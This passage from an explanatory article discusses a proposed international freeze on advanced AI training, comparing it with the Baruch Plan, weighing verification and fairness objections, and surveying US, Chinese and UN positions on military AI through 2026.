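The agreement could limit large AI training runs fairly well, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and a handful of companies make the chips. Research is much harder to limit, yet the limits on training depend on it, because each unnoticed discovery makes a smaller data centre more dangerous. Inspectors could slow this weakening of the training limits but probably not stop it. The agreement might give some confidence of a delay of several years, but it is meant to be able to last for decades.

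*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that UN bodies are also poorly suited to including private companies, which do most AI development. Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference from nuclear weapons. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more of them add little. AI has no obvious point at which further progress adds little, so a government would always have something to gain by cheating.

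The comparison with 1946 offers some hope. The United States and China both have advanced AI, so both would give something up, whereas in 1946 only one side had the bomb. They also know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then. But transparency still conflicts with security, because a data centre that trains language models may also do military work, and neither government wants the other's inspectors inside it. Baruch warned in his speech, reproduced in *The Baruch Plan*, that safeguards could not by themselves guarantee that a determined aggressor would not build the bomb.

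Critics also worry that a freeze would protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Under the draft, companies could keep selling their existing models, but newcomers could not legally train competing ones. The United States and China would hold vetoes, while India, France and Brazil would not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Many governments would probably see an AI treaty run by two countries the same way.

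Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the few people who controlled the first superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weaker if AI improves gradually and competitors catch up within months, as they have so far. The draft does allow other countries to join the council, and giving them a real share of the benefits would make the freeze easier to accept.

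### Where governments stand

Governments have mostly discussed narrower limits on how armies use AI. The oldest talks at the United Nations concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one country can hold up a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026, and a group of government experts was due to report to the convention's review conference that November. The General Assembly has backed the talks by large majorities, but the United States and Russia voted against its resolution in late 2025.

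The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI as a whole in December 2024 and asked governments for their views. A second resolution, a year later, arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI, but it is limited to non-military uses. None of these UN measures would limit research. Outside the UN, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026 endorsed its declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

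The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have taken different public positions on international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. But its proposal emphasizes shared development and access for poorer countries, and Xi Jinping's call in 2026 for more open-source AI suggests that China is unlikely to support a ban on publishing research.

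The United States and China have nevertheless moved to restrict AI when they saw a threat to themselves. In 2026 the United States shut foreigners out of two Anthropic models and asked companies to suspend research on breaking codes, while China proposed new export bans and licences for its own AI technology. Each acted alone, without giving a rival any right to check that the restrictions were followed.

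The United States and China have reached one agreement on military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to admit inspectors, stop any research or give up a weapon, which probably explains why they could agree.
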